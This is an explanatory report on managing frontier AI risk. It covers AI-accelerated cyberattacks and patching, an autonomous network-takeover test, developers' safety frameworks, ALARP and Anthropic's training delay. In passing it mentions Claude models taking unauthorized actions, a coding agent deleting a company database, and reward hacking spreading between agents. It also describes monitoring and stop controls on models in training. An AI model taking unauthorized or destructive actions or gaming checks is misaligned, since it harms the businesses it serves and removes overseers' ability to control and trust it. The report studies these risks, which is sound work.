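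Attackers need far less time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already warned that the time between when a flaw is discovered and when attackers use it had fallen to days, and that AI could reduce it to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) puts it at 15 minutes with AI. The article was contributed and features Siemens Energy, which sells to utilities, so the figure is better read as the speed an attack can reach than as an average.

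### How long a head start has to be

Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in a widely used program. Defenders with the model take 30 days to confirm and report the flaw, 14 days to write the patch and 90 days to install it. Attackers with an equally capable model take 3 days to find and exploit the same flaw. The table counts days from when the first users get the model.

| Situation | Patch released | Patch installed | Attack possible | Days exposed |
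|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 44 | 134 | 3 | 131 |
| Defenders get it 180 days early | 44 | 134 | 183 | 0 |
| Defenders get it 180 days early, but take 120 days to report the flaw | 134 | 224 | 183 | 41 |
| Defenders get it 180 days early, but attackers learn of the flaw from the patch | 44 | 134 | 47 | 87 |

Early access protects users if reporting a flaw, patching it and installing the patch takes less time than the head start plus the attackers' three days. A head start of 180 days is at the short end of Anthropic's forecast. With a year, users would be protected even from the flaw that went unreported for 120 days.

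The last row is the most worrying because a longer head start does not change it. Publishing a patch tells attackers where the flaw was. Google has reported that hackers use AI to work backward from security patches to the flaws they fix (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Once a patch is public, users have about as long to install it as attackers need to understand it. The software industry conventionally withholds the details of a flaw for around 45 days after the patch appears, but that helps less if a model can reconstruct them.

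So a head start is most useful for software that updates itself. If the program installed its patch within three days, the exposure in the last row would disappear.

The timeline also makes prevention and damage limitation complementary, whereas for the shopping assistant each made the other less valuable. A temporary restriction on the model gives patching time to work, but is only worthwhile if the patching happens. If nobody patches anything during the 180 days, the same attacks happen six months later and do the same harm. A permanent restriction would not depend on patching in this way, but it would have to hold against every developer.

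One buffer is also not enough, because a stronger model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed. That would start another race while maintainers are still working through the reports from the previous one.

### The December test

Patching removes known flaws, but a well-secured network should also survive some unknown ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on December 1, 2026, gave new evidence about how well networks do so. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can take them over. In April of that year, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. Zero Energy is the hardest network the institute has built, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

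OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test conditions favored the models. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra against a real company would face obstacles that were absent from the test.

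Testing without safeguards is the right choice for the resilience argument, though, whose premise is that somebody will eventually have such a model without them. The lack of a security team matters more, because hardening includes noticing and responding to an intruder, and the test measured neither. The test is therefore evidence that strong passive defenses are not enough against these models, but it does not show whether an alert defender would have stopped them.

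The low price is a problem even for alert defenders. If they stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, and each attempt cost as much as that fastest run, an attacker who could keep trying would spend only about $5,000 on computing for each success. Defenders do much better if they block an intruder after the first few attempts than if they treat each attempt separately.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by saying organizations must reassess their resilience now. Defenders can use the same kind of model. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. The two organizations hope this work will preserve an advantage for defenders. One lasting advantage is that defenders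 have permission to examine their own networks from the inside before anyone attacks them.

The result also fits Anthropic's forecast. Less than eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, another company had two models that could beat a much harder network. Those models have safeguards in public use, though, so the buffer has ended for rival developers but not yet for everyone else.

### What hardening costs

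Open-source maintainers do much of the work, and many are unpaid. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In October the company began offering a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects. The company has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything, and those maintainers then have to check the reports themselves.

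Time that maintainers spend on harmless bugs delays patches for dangerous ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that of the 34 Stenberg had analyzed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Reports also tend to overstate the danger. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%.

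Patches can also break the systems they protect. In November 2026, several large organizations had outages within a week, and many people suspected an attack or AI. Grantham-Philips and colleagues collected the explanations for the outages.

| Organization | Date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 11 | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had been installing since the summer |
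| Federal Aviation Administration | November 13 | A malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| Apple | November 17 | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 17 | Routine maintenance, according to the agency; security patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

The aviation fault stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was "not under systemic attack" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

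Officials have linked only the NSA outage to the rush to patch. In October, the authorities urged everyone to update PHP, a language that runs websites around the world, after AI helped find serious vulnerabilities in it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after that patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. Microsoft and Apple also blamed changes to their own software, but neither said that the change was a response to flaws found by AI. The outages are therefore weak evidence that AI-driven patching is already causing widespread disruption, but better evidence of how much disruption a faulty change can cause, whatever the reason for it.

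Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Testing a patch first makes an outage less likely but leaves the flaw open for longer. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that would cost a company $1m, and ten days of testing would cut that chance to 0.2%. Testing would reduce the expected cost of an outage by $18,000. If a break-in would cost $20m and has a 0.005% chance of happening on each day without the patch, waiting ten days would add $10,000 in expected break-in costs, so the company should test first.

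If AI makes break-ins four times as likely, waiting costs $40,000 and the company should install the patch at once. Even at the original attack rate, it should install the patch at once if it can reverse a bad one within minutes, because an outage then costs $100,000 instead of $1m and testing saves only $1,800. Being able to recover from a bad patch thus replaces some of the testing that would have prevented it, and lets the company close the flaw ten days sooner. After the outages, a trade group for infrastructure operators similarly told chief executives to prioritize their most important assets and test their response and recovery (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*).

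### Equipment that is hard to patch

A browser can update itself overnight, but the software in a pump controller or medical device may have no update mechanism, or its manufacturer may have gone out of business. AI can find flaws in this software too. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports newly discovered flaws in internet-connected devices and in the embedded software that critical infrastructure uses. Finding a flaw early in a device that will never get a patch helps only if the owner can protect the device in some other way.

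Owners of a device that doesn't receive updates can often disconnect it from the internet, put it behind a computer that does receive them, or replace it. Anthropic recommends controls that do not depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as secure default settings, a second login step and detailed logs. These precautions are sensible, but someone has to pay for them and keep them working. The NCSC expects a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. A small water company's systems may well be among the more vulnerable.

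The main practical objection to resilience is that it requires action from many more people than nonproliferation does, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept. They think governments have neglected resilience because it demands better ordinary policymaking, whereas restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to justify. The objection is stronger for installing patches, which every user has to do, than for writing them, since one repair to an open-source library can protect everyone who uses it.

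### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, which lets anyone run the model and remove its safeguards. The best of these open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. Once a closed model has a dangerous capability, a hospital or power company may therefore have less time than it needs to replace its old equipment before an open-weight model has the capability too. After that, the capability stays available permanently because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

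Supporters of resilience can reply that this is a reason to start hardening early. A patched flaw stays patched no matter who runs the model, while a developer's controls apply only to its own model. Hardening also covers a risk that policies focused on a model's release can miss. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that some of the most serious dangers may come from a company's internal use of a model, before any release decision.

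The reply establishes that hardening is necessary, but not that developers can stop restricting access. In the timeline above, eliminating the 180-day head start exposes users for an extra 131 days, unless attackers can learn the flaw from the patch anyway. Each additional month of head start is useful as long as most of the reported flaws have no patch.

### Pandemics

Toner's examples of misuse include new bioweapons as well as hacking, and the case for resilience is much weaker for bioweapons. A programmer can copy a patch to a million computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to administer it. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine exceptionally fast, and that was still almost eleven months after scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus. If infections double every five days, there are 64 times as many after a 30-day delay, and a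 late response cannot undo the deaths that have already happened.

Society can prepare without knowing the pathogen by improving ventilation in buildings, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring sewage for unfamiliar viruses. These measures would also limit the damage from natural outbreaks, so they may be worth their cost whatever AI can do. But refitting a country's buildings takes years, and a buffer of 6 to 12 months would end before most of the work was done. Another common proposal, requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders, is prevention at a different point.

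Whether an adaptation buffer is long enough therefore depends on how much time the particular defense needs. A few months may be plenty to patch a browser that updates itself, so a developer can reasonably plan to release a capable model once the patches are in place. The same few months would achieve little against a pathogen, so the developer has a much stronger reason to keep the capability restricted.

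## Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

Developers usually follow rules they wrote themselves when deciding how tightly to restrict a dangerous capability. After a 2024 summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks. In its framework, a company lists the capabilities it considers dangerous in a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), chooses safeguards for them, and explains how it will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

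### What triggers the safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie their safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the latest that Anthropic (2026) listed on December 2. A model crosses a threshold if it could:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon
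- replace the rare experts needed to design new ones, which might do as much harm as COVID-19 or more
- commit sabotage, in a job with extensive access, that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including teams that develop AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI does not release a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical capability, it must also meet this standard during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version did not yet specify the safeguards for Critical capabilities.

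OpenAI needed those safeguards by September 2026, when Astra became the first model it rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

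Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

### How likelihood and severity enter the decision

None of the three frameworks requires separate estimates of how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. They mostly use severity as a cutoff. The company decides which harms are severe enough to count and then asks whether its safeguards make them unlikely enough.

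OpenAI sets its threshold for severe harm at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It judges how likely such harm is with its safeguards in place. Anthropic sets no numerical threshold and refers instead to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. It promises to publish an analysis of the risk that remains after its safeguards for each type of threat. Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk, but the policy does not require a probability or a death toll. Google DeepMind aims to address risks in proportion to their severity and explicitly decides whether they are acceptable.

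When a safety framework requires safeguards for any possible harm above a cutoff, limiting the damage often doesn't change which safeguards a developer needs. Suppose better vaccine stockpiles would cut the deaths from an engineered pandemic from ten million to five million. Five million deaths would still be catastrophic, so the developer would need the same safeguards. By contrast, under the functional-safety standards for factories and cars, a lower severity can justify a less reliable safety function.

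Developers also use different tests for accepting the remaining risk. OpenAI asks whether it has sufficiently minimized the risk, without weighing the benefits. Anthropic asks whether the benefits to the world justify the risk. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision.

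It is risky to let a developer argue that its model adds little danger because competitors sell similar ones, since every developer can make the same argument. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, withdrawing one reduces the danger very little, so each company can call its own contribution small. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

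### Which safeguards limit damage

Most of the safeguards in these frameworks are preventive, at least if failure means someone using a model to cause a catastrophe. Filters block dangerous requests, access controls keep out untrusted users, and security measures stop thieves from copying the model.

The clearest damage limits apply during research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training models in isolated environments, along with monitoring and incident response. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training runs have no internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

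A model can still do serious damage within a time limit, though. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order, so if the monitors take ten minutes to detect a problem, the model has almost eleven minutes to act.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers only irreversible sabotage, which the company says would generally have to go unnoticed. Monitoring can therefore limit the damage by catching sabotage in time to undo it. For new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to an attack early. Those measures could save many lives, but governments would have to fund and carry them out.

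OpenAI decides which risks to track partly by whether the damage could be limited. Under its framework, one criterion for tracking a category of risk is that the harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. It is sensible to insist on preventing such harms, provided the company is right about which harms it can remedy.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares all twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%.

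| Area | Median score | Score for matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

Under analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company accepts, even a framework combining the companies' best practices would score only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether the residual risk is too high or notice when a company starts accepting more. For the risk of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

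The scores have several limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, so a company may do more or less than it promises. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and other reviewers might have scored the same text differently. Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's colleagues on the study, was also the lead author of the proposal that supplied the criteria, so a low score partly reflects how much a company's framework differs from his team's approach. That approach sorts safeguards into those that prevent theft or escape, those that prevent misuse, and processes that provide evidence of safety, so a company that was unusually good at limiting damage would probably score little higher for it.

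Still, the low scores fit a wider pattern. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that new safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the assessment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version also added regular risk reports. It probably keeps outsiders better informed but makes the company's actions harder to predict.

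### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York all use developers' frameworks. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | Before an incident | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Set measurable risk tiers with a safety margin, go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, and give the framework to the EU's AI Office | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
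| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | Report within 72 hours |

The EU code comes closest to a rule about acceptable risk. It requires companies to set a safety margin that allows for the possibility that people, or the model itself, will bypass or disable a safeguard. A company therefore cannot justify accepting a risk by assuming that every safeguard will work. Property insurers make a similar allowance when they estimate fire losses with the sprinklers out of order. However, each company still chooses its own risk tiers and the size of its margin.

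California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of property damage, in one incident. The law counts only certain kinds of contribution, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Its threshold is much lower than OpenAI's cutoff of thousands of casualties. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

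New York's legislature originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1bn in damage, and barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Later amendments replaced most of that text with wording close to California's and removed the ban.

California's 50-person threshold gives damage limitation an odd advantage over prevention. If a developer could ensure that an incident would injure at most 40 people and cause less than $1bn in property damage, the risk would no longer count as catastrophic. Making an incident that injured 60 people a thousand times rarer would not change the classification unless the risk became too remote to be material. The law does not set a probability of catastrophe above which a developer must stop.

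California can fine a large developer up to $1m each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely. The maximum fine is far smaller than the cost of a disaster.

### ALARP when the cost of failure is known

Under Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, an operator may forgo a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying this test to machine learning and other complex models. Three of the paper's five authors are affiliated with the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

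The example is a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. An inspector charges £350 per image. The network costs almost nothing to run but sometimes misses a defect, which can later make a pipe leak or a pressure vessel burst. In a mixed approach, an inspector checks only images where the network reports cracking or missing weld metal. The table gives the average cost per image, including repairs and later failures.

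| Actual state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Mixed approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Missing weld metal | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

If the three defects are equally common, the mixed approach is cheaper than the inspector when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. The comparison is biased against the network because it assumes that inspectors never make mistakes.

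Di Francesco and colleagues also calculate how much further testing is worth. The network caught all 60 welds with missing metal in the test set, but they do not assume that it always will. For 100 such images, learning its true error rates would be worth at most £5,107. They treat the risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth, which is a more lenient standard than gross disproportion.

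The method works because the cost of a failure has a known range. About three-quarters of failures are minor and cost around £50,000, while the rest average £240,000. If every failure cost ten times as much, the mixed approach would be worthwhile only if at least about 98% of welds were sound. If the cost had no upper limit, it would be worthwhile only if every weld was sound, which would make inspection unnecessary.

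### Can ALARP handle an unlimited loss?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recommend ALARP for frontier AI as part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They complain that AI safety cases tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers start the argument with the first design decisions. OpenAI has since moved partway toward this view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

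Feakins and colleagues identify a problem with multiplying likelihood by severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". To avoid this problem, they propose reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which would let a developer deploy the model once further safety measures would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove.

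The test does not work if the loss is literally infinite. It requires a developer to adopt a measure unless it costs more than *k* × *aL*, where *a* is the cut in probability, *L* is the loss and *k* is the multiple that counts as gross. If *L* is infinite, so is *k* × *aL*, however small *a* is, and the developer would have to adopt every measure that lowers the probability at all, including never building the model. The test also could not rank measures, since cutting the probability by one in ten and by one in a billion would both have infinite value. And if waiting also carried some chance of catastrophe, perhaps because a more careless rival would build the model first, the expected losses from building and from waiting would both be infinite, and comparing them would be meaningless.

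ALARP can only be applied if the loss has a finite value. At the £1.65m per death that HSE once used, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to about £13,200 trillion, though that figure ignores future generations and HSE never meant the value for such a case. At that figure, a measure that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would be worth £13.2bn, and a developer required to spend up to 10 times what the measure is worth would have to pay up to £132bn. If the measure lowered the chance by only one in a billion, the developer would have to pay at most £132m. Nobody can measure such small changes in the probability of extinction, so the calculation can support almost any decision.

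HSE's bands of tolerability work better because the upper limit for a member of the public, about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, does not depend on the total loss. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be ten times the limit, and the developer would have to reduce it almost regardless of cost.

The limit for "broadly acceptable" risks works less well. A 1 in a million chance of extinction each year would put each person's risk at around that limit, but the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year.

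### The argument that frontier AI has no known bound

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer reach a much stricter conclusion. They wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their piece predates the essay by Feakins and colleagues but contains the obvious reply to that essay.

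Collman and colleagues argue that most projects have a limited range of outcomes. A bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, and the bridge's builders can estimate the worst case reasonably well. Frontier AI developers cannot, because any list of foreseeable dangers will be incomplete. Testing does not solve this problem, since it shows only the minimum a model can do. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish an estimate of the total risk, including dangers nobody has thought of, along with the reliability of their safeguards and the residual risk they would accept, and to stop if the risk exceeds the benefits.

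A model's failure on a capability test is weak evidence that the damage it can do is limited, because someone may later find a better way of prompting it. But some models clearly do have limits, even if the exact limits are unknown. A model that can barely write a working program is not going to defeat a bank's security, however badly it behaves. Anthropic expects early safety arguments about sabotage to rely heavily on what the models cannot do.

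The essay also calls for numbers that its own argument suggests nobody can calculate. Collman and colleagues accept this but prefer a published guess, because others can criticize it and the developer can update it. A guess is also enough for some decisions. For example, if a developer's honest estimate of the annual chance of extinction ranges from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000, even the lowest figure is above the British limit.

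Without a damage limit, a regulator can no longer apply the "gross disproportion" test by comparing a safeguard's cost with the value of the harm it averts. The regulator could instead cap the likelihood of a catastrophe, as aviation regulators do, and disregard cost when the likelihood exceeds the cap. Below the cap, developers could start with the safeguards that reduce the likelihood most for their cost.

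Good practice would set a minimum for safety measures. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Once one developer has accepted that cost, its competitors can hardly claim that it is grossly disproportionate. Showing that a model's risk is below the cap is difficult, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no measured frequency.

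### Anthropic chooses to wait

If a developer can neither limit the damage from a failure nor show that a failure is unlikely, it can postpone the risk. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

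Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). For 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company will not use the model for research into making AI more capable.

These are all preventive measures. The pause in releases stops the public from misusing a new model, but it doesn't prevent misuse by the company's own staff or harm the model might do inside the company.

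Whether the six weeks reduce the risk depends on what Anthropic does with them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that a slowdown should last long enough to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than a fixed period. Anthropic came closer to this earlier in the year, when it paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorized actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

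### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the six weeks.

The 14-day wait may matter more because it recurs with every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei has proposed for the whole industry, would delay it by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could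 greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year.

These estimates measure how much extra time the world gets before dangerous AI arrives, not how much safer Anthropic will be in January. Six weeks may be plenty of time to fix a known hole in the company's security, even if it is far too little to work out how to control a superintelligent system.

The delay also seems to have cost the company little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, though share prices can rise for many reasons. Suppose the six weeks cost £10bn. The ALARP test, using the figure of £13,200 trillion for human extinction and a factor of 10, would make the delay compulsory if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 13 million. That is a very small reduction, but the delay would have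 to lower the chance rather than raise it.

### The case against pausing

Opponents of a longer pause argue that it could raise the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. He believes careful choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism without arguing for it.

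If AI speeds up medical research, some patients will die because of a delay in developing it, and an ALARP calculation would have to count those deaths against the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived.

In June 2026, Anthropic argued against one company pausing alone. According to Quartz (2026), it said this would change who leads the field without giving society a proper chance to deliberate. A credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped too. Checking is hard because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

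The argument is reasonable against an indefinite halt by one company, but weaker against a short delay. A developer that delayed for six weeks would lose its lead only if a competitor was less than six weeks behind, and the delay would make the world less safe only if that competitor was also less careful. Anthropic evidently thought the risk worth taking in November, although its policy requires a delay only in some cases, such as when the company clearly leads with a highly capable model.

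Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes the two countries need an agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations, and resume only if China was determined to race regardless.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h when the driver ought to stop. He supposes that superintelligence might be six generations of Claude away once AI begins to improve itself. Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation would then add up to 84 days.

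## Why damage limits can fail as AI becomes more capable

A developer may have good evidence of the most damage one generation of its model can do, but that evidence may not apply to the next. A stronger model may get past barriers that stopped the previous one. Users are also likely to run more copies of it and trust it with more, which can raise the worst possible loss even if the model behaves no worse.

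### A thousand agents with one fault

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents. Each fails on about one day in 1,000, and each failure costs $10,000, the most the company lets one agent spend or destroy. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent fails each day, for an average daily loss of $10,000. Seven or more agents fail on the same day only about once in 33 years.

Now suppose every failure has the same cause, such as a faulty update. On 999 days in 1,000 nothing goes wrong, but on the remaining day all the agents fail and the company loses $10m. The expected loss is still $10,000 a day, and no agent has exceeded its limit.

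| | Independent failures | A tenth of each agent's risk is shared | All the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| How often all 1,000 agents fail together | Practically never | Once in 27 years | Once in 2.7 years |
| Chance of a first year without a $10m day | Almost 100% | 96% | 69% |

When a tenth of the risk is shared, the company is unlikely to notice, because on most days it sees an ordinary $10,000 failure. After several years, it could conclude that it understands its losses.

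Better AI can make agents more likely to fail together. If one model becomes clearly superior, companies have good reason to replace a mixture of models with copies of that one. Suppose the switch halves each agent's failure rate but raises the share of that risk common to all agents from a tenth to a half. The expected loss falls by half to $5,000 a day, but a day with a $10m loss comes about once every 11 years instead of once every 27.

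### The San Francisco blackout

The shared cause can also come from outside the AI. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

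Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before proceeding. For a single car, stopping to request it is a sensible way to limit the damage from a misjudgment. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

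The procedure had worked in smaller outages, but that was poor evidence that it would work in a larger one, because there is almost no sign of trouble until requests exceed capacity. Suppose Waymo could answer 2,400 requests an hour. An outage that produced 2,000 an hour would cause no backlog, but at 3,000 an hour the backlog would grow by 600 every hour, and after two hours a car would wait half an hour for an answer.

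A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets might require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a company that handles each car as a separate case.

Waymo has said it is giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they hesitate less. It introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. The limit failed mainly because the number of cars had grown, and any safeguard that relies on a fixed amount of human attention can fail in the same way.

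### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also pick up faults from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of them running the same OpenAI model.

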